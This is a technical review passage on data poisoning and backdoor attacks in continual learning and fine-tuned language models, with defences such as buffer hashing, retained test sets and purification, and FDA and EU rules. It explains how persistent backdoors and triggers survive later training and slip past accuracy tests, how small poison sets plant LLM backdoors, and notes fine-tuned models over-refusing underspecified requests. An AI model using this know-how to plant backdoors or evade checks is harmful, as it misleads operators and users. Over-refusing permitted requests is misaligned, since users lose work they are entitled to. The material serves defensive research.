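*On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) describes a test in which accuracy fell as a larger share of examples received random wrong labels on entering the buffer.

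Ariffin and colleagues tested a much more powerful attacker, who could write to the buffer directly. The attacker changed the label of every stored example to a random wrong one. Overall accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the buffer held only 1% of each class.

They describe this attack as easy to notice, which is true for an operator who can test every class. An operator who can test only the newest task would probably have seen nothing wrong. That task makes up 1,181 of the 227,723 test examples, or 0.52%, almost exactly the model's overall accuracy. The average of the model's scores for the eight classes was 0.21, close to the 0.25 it would get by recognising two classes perfectly and the rest not at all. The model therefore seems to have learned the newest task well and got nearly everything else wrong. (Ariffin and colleagues conclude that it failed on the newest task too,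 but they infer this from overall accuracy.)

In their other attack, stored examples carried a timing pattern and the label "benign". Overall accuracy stayed at 97.8% or higher, but the model classified most malicious traffic with the pattern as benign. The success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements. The other three exceeded 100%, with one at 220%, because the calculation included some errors that adding the pattern had not caused. All the results come from one dataset and one random seed. Attackers don't necessarily need access to the buffer to plant a lasting backdoor, since *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes backdoors that work against both replay and regularisation-based methods.

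None of these experiments measures how the damage grows with each replay or shows that stored poison always spreads, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred every image in one CIFAR-10 task, GDumb's final accuracy on that task fell from 68.0% to 0.9%. GDumb learns only from its buffer, so the blurred images must have been in it, but accuracy on later tasks rose slightly, from 66.7% to 69.1%. The blur didn't harm those tasks, probably because the clean images in the buffer limited its effect, which can't happen when every stored example has a wrong label.

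### Choosing what to store

The obvious protection is to screen examples before storing them. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) warned that storing examples without accounting for wrong labels inevitably makes the model worse. Mislabelled examples often have a high loss, so a selection rule that prefers difficult examples may collect them.

Recent tests of screening use random mistakes instead of attacks. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 20%, 40% and 60% of labels wrong and buffers of 2,000 and 4,000 images. Its method, SPHERE, takes account of how an example relates to its neighbours. When label noise was moderate or high, SPHERE improved all three replay methods it was added to. It also helped a system that estimates how trustworthy each stored label is.

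Screening labels wouldn't stop an attacker who leaves them correct. Herding might even help such an attacker, because it selects typical examples. In Li and Ditzler's tests, several filters rated altered photographs as slightly more typical than clean ones.

Waiting before adding an example to the buffer allows its label to be checked a second time. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that scores how well each new example fits its label and holds the example in a waiting area. When that area is full, a newer version of the scoring model scores the example again. If both versions accept the label, the example enters the clean buffer. If both reject it, the example goes into a separate buffer for noisy examples. If only one accepts it, the system discards the example.

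This method was designed to handle mistakes in human feedback. A patient attacker might get past it, because the newer model may have learned from the same poisoned batch and could be more likely to accept it. A longer delay would give users time to report faults, but the operator would have to keep the waiting data longer.

Quotas limit how much of the buffer one source can fill. Under reservoir sampling, a supplier who sends 90% of the examples gets about 90% of the places. A quota for each class stops one class from crowding out the others, but a supplier who provides every example of a class still fills all of that class's places. Where several suppliers cover the same class, a limit for each supplier would help more than a class quota. Rare classes are the most exposed. For example, one kind of attack in Ariffin and colleagues' data had only seven training examples, so a few poisoned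 ones could have made up most of the model's training data for that attack.

*CARES* (2026) combines class-aware allocation with a search for examples that cover the variety within each class. It did particularly well when some classes were much rarer than others, and remained competitive when labels were noisy. It chooses examples using a fixed model instead of the one being trained, so poison that has already damaged the model in training couldn't influence what enters the buffer next. Its tests did not include a deliberate attacker.

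### Checking that nobody has changed the buffer

The operator can record a hash of each buffered example and its label together, then check the hashes before each training run. The hashes have to be stored where someone with access to the buffer can't change them. This check would detect labels altered in storage, as in Ariffin and colleagues' experiment, but not labels that were already wrong when they arrived. Ariffin and colleagues recommend integrity protection and regular checks of stored labels and features, but they did not test either.

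Hashes also don't protect the choice of which stored examples to replay. Sharshar and colleagues showed that an insider who controls only this choice can increase forgetting while keeping the number of replayed examples unchanged and the mix of classes close to normal. Every stored example would pass its hash check. An operator using simple random sampling could guard against this by generating the random choices on a separate, trusted system and comparing them with the examples the model received.

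No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested hashes, quotas or a delay against someone deliberately poisoning a buffer.

### Storage limits and deletion duties

A buffer of 2,000 CIFAR photographs takes up only about 6 megabytes uncompressed. Long sequences are a bigger problem, because more and more classes must share a fixed number of slots. In *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy with a buffer of 20,000 images began to fall after a few dozen tasks. After 500 tasks, the buffer held only a few images per class and accuracy had dropped considerably. A bigger buffer would help only up to a point, because a model with limited compute can train on only a fraction of it. The buffer would do little to stop an attacker who targets an old task late in such a sequence.

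Deletion duties are harder to work around. An operator who must erase all of a task's data can't keep a buffer of it. If the duty applies only when a person asks, the operator can keep a buffer but must store a link between each example and its owner to find that person's examples. The operator must also record authorised deletions in the log of hashes, or each one will look like tampering.

Examples also leave traces in the model after they are deleted, and the model is most likely to have memorised those stored in the buffer. The 2022 experiments with mislabelled buffers included an attempt to work out from a trained model which first-task examples had been in its buffer. The signs of memorisation were stronger with smaller buffers. A hospital that stored only 20 scans per disease to limit its privacy risk might therefore leave clearer traces of those patients in its model than if it had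 stored more.

An operator could fill the buffer with examples from sources other than the people whose data it must delete. A hospital could use scans from patients who had agreed to long-term storage, and a maker of household robots could photograph its own test rooms. Such substitutes would be less like the deleted data, and how well they would protect against poisoning is unknown. But the buffer in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments seems to have worked because it contained clean images of the other classes, which an operator can often get elsewhere.

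## Testing every earlier task after each update

To find out whether a model has forgotten an old task, an operator needs a retained test set, a few hundred labelled examples of that task that the model never trains on. The operator reruns every such set after each update, in five steps:

1. Before training on a task, set aside some labelled examples, ideally from a different source than the training data.
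2. After training, test the model on them and record the score and each answer as the baseline.
3. Decide how far the score may fall before an update counts as a failure.
4. Train a copy of the model on the next task, then run the tests for all the earlier tasks on the copy.
5. Put the copy into service only if every score is within its limit. Otherwise, stay with the old version and keep the new data until somebody has inspected them.

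Operators of models that learn while in service can't block a bad update, so they have to roll it back. They should keep saved weights from several tasks earlier, because the attack by Kang and colleagues may not damage performance on a poisoned task until the model has learned a later, clean task.

The tests need little storage or computation. Storing 670 CIFAR photographs for each of fifty tasks takes about 100 megabytes, and running all the tests takes 33,500 predictions. By comparison, Pawlak and colleagues trained for 200 passes over each task, which for a CIFAR-10 task of 10,000 images means two million predictions, plus the weight updates.

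### How many examples a test needs

A test score is an estimate that varies slightly with the examples sampled. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true accuracy p and n examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy with 100 examples, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The fall from 90% to 60% that Han and colleagues caused is ten standard errors, so 100 examples would be enough to detect it clearly.

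Smaller losses need more examples. The number required is roughly

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

In this formula, p₀ is the baseline accuracy and p₁ is the accuracy after the update. The value of z_α depends on the false-alarm rate the operator will accept for an undamaged task, and is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The value of z_β depends on the desired chance of detecting real damage, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the formula gives ((0.4935 + 0.2830)/0.03)², or about 670 examples. The table shows roughly how many examples are needed to detect other losses from a 90% baseline, at two false-alarm rates.

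| Accuracy after the update | Examples needed, 5% false alarms | Examples needed, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 70 | 160 |
| 85% | 250 | 600 |
| 87% | 670 | 1,630 |
| 89% | 5,700 | 14,200 |

The second column is for a single test. An operator who tests fifty earlier tasks at the 5% level gets an average of 2.5 false alarms per harmless update. If the tests are independent, 92% of harmless updates set off at least one alarm, so an operator who blocked every flagged update would rarely release one.

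Allowing a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each test cuts the average to 0.05 false alarms per update. Small losses become harder to catch, but large ones are almost as easy to catch as before. With 100 examples per task, the operator could raise an alarm only when the model gets fewer than 80 right. Fifty undamaged tasks would then cause about one false alarm in 25 updates, and the test would almost never miss a fall to 60% accuracy. The operator could also retest each flagged task on fresh examples, since a classifier normally gives the same answers when rerun on the old ones.

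These figures assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly, but the test that measures it has its own error. Using the same examples before and after the update reduces this problem, because the operator can count the answers that changed. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measures forgetting this way, counting right answers that became wrong separately from wrong answers that became right. If 4% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, the net loss is 3 points, and about 340 examples are enough to detect it. If the rates are 9% and 6%, the net loss is the same, but detecting it takes about 1,030 examples.

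The operator also has to allow for ordinary forgetting. With clean data, the EWC model that Abbasi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 lost 5.2 points per earlier task, so a limit of 3 points would have blocked many harmless updates. If the limit applies only to the change since the last update, a model could lose one point per update and be down twenty points after twenty updates without failing the test. Comparing each score with both the original baseline and the last version catches this gradual loss.

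Most of the damage in the experiments is far larger than these limits. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred one of two classes, a model protected by learning without forgetting lost 18.5 points on earlier tasks, a drop the operator could easily have detected with a hundred examples. Operators miss losses of this size because they kept no old data to test with. Some attacks cause smaller losses. Li and Ditzler's altered photographs lowered accuracy on the first task from 78.3% to 75.6%, and reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 1,500 examples.

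### Where retained tests fail

A legal duty to delete all of a task's records also covers the test examples. If the law instead lets individuals request deletion, the operator should remove the examples of those who ask and recalculate the baseline from the remaining answers. Otherwise, the change in the test set will look like a change in the model. If the law limits storage to six months, the operator can test the task only during that time.

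Test sets also become outdated. A spam filter that still scores 95% on messages from three years ago may be missing most current spam. A model can fail an old test because it has correctly learned that something changed. Operators therefore need to replace old examples periodically. If they test the same version of the model on both the old and new sets, they can tell how much of a difference in score comes from the examples rather than from changes to the model.

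An average can hide a loss of accuracy on a small subgroup. Suppose 5% of the ship photographs were taken at night, and an update reduces accuracy on those from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, which is only 1.5 standard errors in a test of 100 images. If the operator instead tests 20 night photographs separately and raises an alarm when the model gets 15 or fewer right, the test catches even a fall to 60% about 95% of the time, with false alarms about 4% of the time. But each subgroup needs its own test, and the operator has to think of the subgroup in advance. These tests will all miss a backdoor unless the examples happen to contain its trigger.

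If a test set is taken from poisoned data, a poisoned model can score higher than a correct one. If a quarter of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, a model that has learned the same errors may score close to 100%, while one that recognises every image correctly scores 75%. An update that repairs the model would appear to make it much worse, and the operator would block it. A test set of a few hundred images is small enough for people to check every label, which is rarely possible for training data.

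An attacker who can change the test set can hide the damage, for example by deleting the examples the model now gets wrong. Lowering the stored baseline score also works, since a fall from 90% to 60% looks like a fall of only five points if the attacker has changed the baseline to 65%. As with a buffer, hashes can reveal changes to the examples, labels and baseline scores. The examples should also be kept secret, because an attacker who knows them could design poison that lowers accuracy on the rest of the task but not on those examples.

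### Synthetic test data

An operator who has to delete the real examples can test on generated ones, but should check before deleting them that the two sets give similar results. The operator could run both sets on several versions of the model, including some deliberately made to forget, and record how closely the scores agree. Even convincing generated images are useless as a test if the model's scores on them barely change when it forgets.

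This check would also catch some of the problems with reconstructed images, which a model may still recognise after it has stopped recognising real ones. It is less informative about kinds of damage that the operator didn't try. The generator must also have been trained on clean data.

### Public benchmarks for fine-tuned language models

Many teams never had the old data. They download an open-weight language model, whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. The developer's training is in effect the first task, and most developers don't release the data they used for it.

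A public benchmark can replace a retained test set. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on industrial data from Panasonic. The researchers tested it before and after fine-tuning on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, because the training method alone doesn't predict how much a model will forget. With that many questions, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points.

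Many other benchmarks are much smaller. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports minimal losses after training an eight-billion-parameter model to write code in FORM, a language for algebra. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Net loss in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | about 240 |
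| GSM8K, school mathematics | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 1 |

The losses in mathematics and programming are too small to distinguish from chance. The loss in general knowledge is about six standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, though modest. The training changed only 0.5% of the model's parameters, which may have limited the forgetting.

Other fine-tuned models lost much more. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Some models got better at mathematics but worse at following an added instruction, such as "answer only in lowercase letters."

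A single benchmark can miss large losses in a model's other abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

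The next table gives average changes in score for three model families after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, which trains a model on example requests and answers. Each change is a percentage of the original model's score.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
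| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Some of these changes may be harmless, since a lawyer might prefer short answers without tables. Others are clearly a problem, such as Gemma models becoming 54.9% less likely to comply with requests that left out some detail, and mostly refusing them instead. Training method mattered more than model size, and larger models did not consistently forget less. In a comparison with matched training conditions, the average loss was 12.7% with instruction fine-tuning and 2.7% with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

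### Lost safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of one and seven billion parameters on two ordinary sets of questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests, and the share it fulfilled rose substantially in every case.

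The results also varied a lot between training runs. In the most extreme case, five models that differed only in their random seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. An operator therefore has to test the exact version that will go into service, since a score for another run is only a rough guide. Picking the best of several runs makes the chosen model look safer than it is, because its better score is partly due to chance.

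When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less of its safety behaviour. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from the new content or format and less from the mechanics of training.

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from single digits to as high as 87%. A hostile supplier could exploit this effect. A reviewer checking the recordings for harmful content would have found none, but a safety test after training would have clearly shown the damage.

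Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the problem as continual learning, with safety training as the first task and a customer's data as the second. They tested several standard methods, including EWC, on language models with two to seven billion parameters, using both harmless data and data containing some harmful examples. All the methods preserved safety better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the best was a form of replay that stores unsafe requests with the safe model's outputs. A company that does its own safety training can keep these examples, but a team that only downloaded the weights would have to write or find them.

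These studies measure one or two rounds of fine-tuning, so they show little about how losses build up over a long sequence of updates. Unlike many operators in the earlier sections, a team with an open-weight model can always keep the original weights. It can run the old and new versions on its own prompts and see where the answers differ, without any of the original data. Someone still has to judge which answers are better.

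Attackers can read public benchmarks, so a poisoner could check that a model trained on the poisoned data still scores well on MMLU before delivering that data. The team's unpublished prompts are harder to anticipate.

### What US regulators expect for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects tests of this kind for medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a significant change to a device. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. For example, the maker of a patient monitor might plan to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms, on condition that the retrained model detects at least as many emergencies as before.

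The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA's December 2024 text sets out the tests in detail. The manufacturer should specify before any update:

- which test data it will use, and how it will keep them away from the people developing the model
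- which measures of performance it will calculate, and what scores the updated device has to reach
- how it will compare the updated device with both the original and the last modified version
- how it will check functions that the update isn't meant to change but might affect

This is close to the procedure for retained test sets, including the comparison with two earlier versions. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the update. It can test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

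The text also covers most of the ways retained tests fail. It includes questions about high-risk subgroups, how newer data will replace older data, whether developers could learn too much about a test set by using it repeatedly, controls against malicious addition or deletion of data, and criteria for returning to a previous version. It doesn't set the number of test examples or the largest acceptable loss, and the manufacturer has to justify both for each device.

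The guidance consists of recommendations, and manufacturers can satisfy the law in other ways. But once the FDA authorises a plan, any significant change outside it will probably need a new application. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. For a device that learns continuously, each update would have to pass its tests without a person reviewing it first.

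### The European rules

The EU AI Act is broader and much less specific about testing. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Two provisions are especially relevant to continual learning. One requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is influenced by its own biased outputs. The other requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, explicitly including data poisoning.

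The article doesn't require a provider to keep test data for earlier tasks or rerun old tests after every update. A provider could argue that consistent performance can't be demonstrated without such tests, but that is an interpretation of the text. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions.

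The EU has an arrangement similar to the FDA's plans. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes that result from a system's continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, makes this exception binding and requires the technical documentation to describe the changes. The exception would hardly cover damage from a poisoned task, since the provider wouldn't have planned it, but someone would have to detect the damage before it could lead to a new assessment.

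Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended rule does not specify whether learning a new task is a significant design change.

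The same regulation lets more operators process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This could help an operator test a subgroup, but it doesn't give operators general permission to store old examples. The EU's AI Office can also order operators under its supervision to retain data it needs to assess compliance, but they can't recover data they have already deleted.

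### Evidence from deployed systems

The attacks in the earlier sections were experiments on research models. Bursztein described attempts to poison a system in service, Gmail's spam filter, but those attackers wanted the filter to accept spam. His account doesn't describe a model losing an earlier task after its operator had deleted that task's data.

It is therefore uncertain how often, if ever, attackers have done this to a deployed continual learner. An operator who kept no old tests would probably see only user complaints and could easily attribute them to ordinary forgetting, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

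## Backdoors that accuracy tests do not show

A backdoored model can pass every retained test because ordinary test examples don't contain the trigger. Umer and colleagues warn that the victim may be slow to notice such a weakness or may never notice it.

An operator who knew the trigger could test for the backdoor in minutes by adding the trigger to a few hundred retained images and measuring the share that the model assigns to the attacker's class. This share, called the attack success rate, is the usual measure of a backdoor. But the operator doesn't know the trigger, which could be anything from a small square to a phrase at the end of a paragraph, or which class the attacker chose.

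Checking the labels of test examples held back from a poisoned delivery can help reveal a backdoor. If 5% of the delivered images have the trigger and a wrong label, someone who checks 100 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who controls the training can avoid this check by adding the trigger during training and leaving the operator's copy of the data clean.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

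Methods that preserve old knowledge can also preserve a backdoor, because they don't distinguish between what the operator wanted the model to learn and what the attacker did. EWC protects the weights that mattered for a poisoned task, which may include the ones the backdoor uses. A buffer can replay poisoned examples, and frozen parameters keep any part of the backdoor they already encode. Without such methods, the model might forget the backdoor within a few tasks, even if the operator had missed the poison.

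In the 2024 preprint *Attack on Prompt: Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho raise this concern about prompt-based learners, which leave a large pretrained model frozen and learn small extra inputs, called prompts, for new tasks. These learners retain old tasks very well and suit operators who receive private data from several suppliers and can't store it. The preprint reports attack success rates of up to 100%, even though the attacker leaves the labels correct and can't see inside the victim model.

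Ordinary backdoors fade. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Guo, Kumar and Tourani planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, using a model trained with the "learning without forgetting" method. The attacks' success rate averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks and fell as the model learned more of them. The backdoors may have been nearly gone by the end, because these averages include the early tasks. The model also seems to have chosen between only two classes per task, in which case a trigger that only made its predictions random would have produced the attacker's answer about half the time.

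### Control over one task's training

Guo, Kumar and Tourani then designed two backdoors to last. In the first attack, the attacker tampers with the training code that the operator uses for every task. In the second, the attacker controls the training of only one task, which requires much more than supplying images, and the other tasks are trained honestly. Someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to train further could use the second attack, as could a contractor hired to carry out one update.

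The table gives results for the single-task attack on CIFAR-10, which plants the backdoor in the first of five tasks. Accuracy is measured on ordinary images, and all figures are percentages. XdG uses a different subset of the network for each task. A-GEM is a more efficient version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's replay method.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
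|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 81 | 80 | 90 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| XdG | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Learning without forgetting | 88 | 83 | 90 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 63 | 89 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 |

The attack lowered ordinary accuracy by one to eight points. An operator without a clean model for comparison would have trouble noticing the drop, because the baseline for the first task comes from a model that already has the backdoor.

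The backdoor also lasted when the attacker planted it in later tasks. On permuted digits, the attack's success rate under EWC stayed between 81% and 97% and fell by less than 1.4 percentage points per task on average. Under A-GEM it stayed between 89% and 93%. At that rate of decline, the success rate under EWC would take more than thirty further tasks to halve, though the experiment had only ten tasks.

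Triggers don't have to look artificial. In one test, the trigger was an orange ball placed in front of the camera. It worked in 86% of the photographs under learning without forgetting and 82% under generative replay, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point. The test used only 200 photographs. In another test, a BERT language model learned to sort online posts by topic over ten tasks, and the trigger was a baseball player's name added to posts about hockey. The model classified an average of 93.4% of these posts as baseball, and still misclassified 85% of them after the last task. Its ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.89 points per task.

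A retained test set might contain an orange ball or a player's name by chance, but one or two wrong answers among hundreds would look like normal errors. Guo, Kumar and Tourani also tested two existing backdoor defences against versions of the attack adapted to each. Attack success fell from 90% to 89.5% with one and to 88% with the other. The defences would probably do better against an attacker who doesn't expect them.

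### A poisoned first task and 34 clean ones

Longer sequences of tasks give a backdoor more time to fade. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) tested sequences of up to 35 tasks on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the items' features and connections. In one dataset, CoraFull, the items are research papers linked by citations. The model classifies each paper by subject, and each task adds two subjects.

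The attacker controls training on the first task and poisons a small share of its data, without knowing anything about the later tasks. The operator trains honestly on those. The trigger is a small group of extra items connected to the item the attacker wants misclassified.

The next table shows results after the last task in the class-incremental setting, where the model chooses among all the classes it has learned. Both learners use replay, and each figure is a percentage averaged over five runs.

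| Learner | Dataset | Tasks | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDGNNs | CoraFull | 35 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 98.7 |
| PDGNNs | Reddit | 20 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| PDGNNs | OGB-Arxiv | 20 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 95.7 |
| CaT-CGL | CoraFull | 35 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| CaT-CGL | Reddit | 20 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| CaT-CGL | OGB-Arxiv | 20 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 99.3 |

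With PDGNNs, the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so even an operator who had trained a clean copy for comparison could hardly have told the two models apart from their accuracy. On CoraFull, the model learned 34 clean tasks after the attack and still gave the attacker's answer almost every time.

The attack had a more visible effect on SSRM, a regularisation-based learner that Li and colleagues tested in the easier task-incremental setting. On CoraFull, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and final accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 86.6%, but average forgetting rose from 3.0 to 6.9 points. An operator who knew how much this learner normally forgets might have noticed the rise, but it would not have pointed to a backdoor in particular.

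Li and colleagues also adapted the single-task attack by Guo, Kumar and Tourani to graphs. It succeeded 78% to 85% of the time in the task-incremental setting but 3% to 6% of the time in the class-incremental setting, where it also cut final accuracy on CoraFull from 78.1% to 39.3%. Any retained test would have shown that drop. A backdoor that lasts in one setting or kind of network may therefore fail in another. These results should be treated with some caution, because Li and colleagues adapted the attack themselves and were proposing a rival one.

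Their theory explains why good retention can help the attacker. In simplified form, they prove that

L_trigger(t) ≤ L_clean(1) + δ + G + drift(t)

L_trigger(t) measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs after t tasks, so a low value means the backdoor still works. L_clean(1) is the model's error on ordinary first-task inputs just after the attack, and δ is how much later training raises that error. G is the gap between the two kinds of error just after the attack. The last term, drift(t), grows with how far the weights move during later tasks.

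δ measures how much the model forgets the first task, so an operator wants it to be small. Many methods keep it small by limiting how far the weights move, which also reduces the drift. Better retention therefore lowers the upper bound on how much the backdoor can weaken. The bound may be too loose to be useful in practice, because drift adds up over the tasks and the proof depends on constants that are hard to measure and on assumptions about how smoothly the network responds to changes in its weights. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that the backdoor lasts.

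Rollback is little help after a poisoned first task, because the only weights from before the attack are untrained ones.

### Language models and 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The experiments give more evidence about how little poison is enough than about how long a backdoor lasts.

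Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks caused rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no measurable protection.

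Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison, and mostly refused harmful requests followed by a phrase similar to the trigger. An auditor who guessed such a phrase would probably have missed the backdoor.

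Clean data had more effect when it came after the poison. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this worked nearly every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kinds of mixture produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

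The Pythia training differs from task-by-task learning in ways that could make a backdoor either more or less durable. The clean data that followed the poison was more of the same general text, whereas a new task brings new classes or a new kind of input, which might overwrite more. But the Pythia training also had no penalty or buffer to protect old knowledge, and these could help preserve a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

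Whether 250 documents would also be enough in a model that learns in separate tasks is unknown.

### Overpowering the trigger

In one kind of backdoor attack, a pattern too faint for people to see makes the model appear to have forgotten a chosen class. Umer and Polikar found that poisoning as little as 1% of the training data was enough for such an attack on handwritten digits. A reviewer who looks at the images will miss the faint pattern but might notice a visible one, as *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) points out. The defence in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* aims to classify images containing the pattern correctly without having to find them.

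The defence exploits that faintness. During training, the operator adds a random, clearly visible pattern as a decoy, so that the model learns to respond to it more strongly than to the attacker's pattern. Presumably the operator also has to add the decoy to each image at test time, since an absent decoy can't override the attacker's pattern. That would be practical for a service that receives images centrally, but less so if other people run copies of the model.

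The operator doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker has targeted, or the trigger's shape, size or location. But the defence depends on the attacker's pattern being weaker than the decoy, and a visible square or an orange ball might not be.

The method is meant to work with any continual learning algorithm, but the experiments used replay, with either stored or generated examples. The defence considerably improved robustness on variants of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With replay, the operator has to store the decoy pattern together with a buffer or a generator. The results are little evidence of how well the defence would work with EWC, which uses neither a buffer nor a generator. The operator also doesn't learn that an attack took place, so the same supplier could try again with a stronger pattern.

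### Purifying each task before the model learns it

In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to remove the poison while the new data still exist. Their system keeps a large pretrained image model fixed and gives each task its own small network, called an expert. The operator freezes each expert after its task, so any backdoor it had learned would remain.

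For each new task, the system takes six steps:

1. Mark as suspicious any image whose label isn't on the list of classes allowed in this task.
2. Split the images of each remaining class into two groups, using the pretrained model's features, and mark the more tightly packed group as suspicious. Images that share a trigger tend to look alike to the model. If the groups are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, keep both.
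3. Train the new expert on the images that remain.
4. Let the experts propose a new label for each suspicious image. Accept it if training on the image with that label would change the classifier in much the same direction as a typical example of the class.
5. Train the expert again, on the kept images and the relabelled ones.
6. Store the average features of each class. When the model is in use, send each image to the expert with the closest class average.

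The fourth step, selective recovery, brings back training images that the second step rejected, many of them harmless. It doesn't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in every task with three kinds of backdoor, including a version of the single-task attack by Guo, Kumar and Tourani. The table gives percentage ranges across the three attacks.

| Dataset | Tasks | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
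|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99.3 | 99.0–99.2 | 0.31–0.51 |
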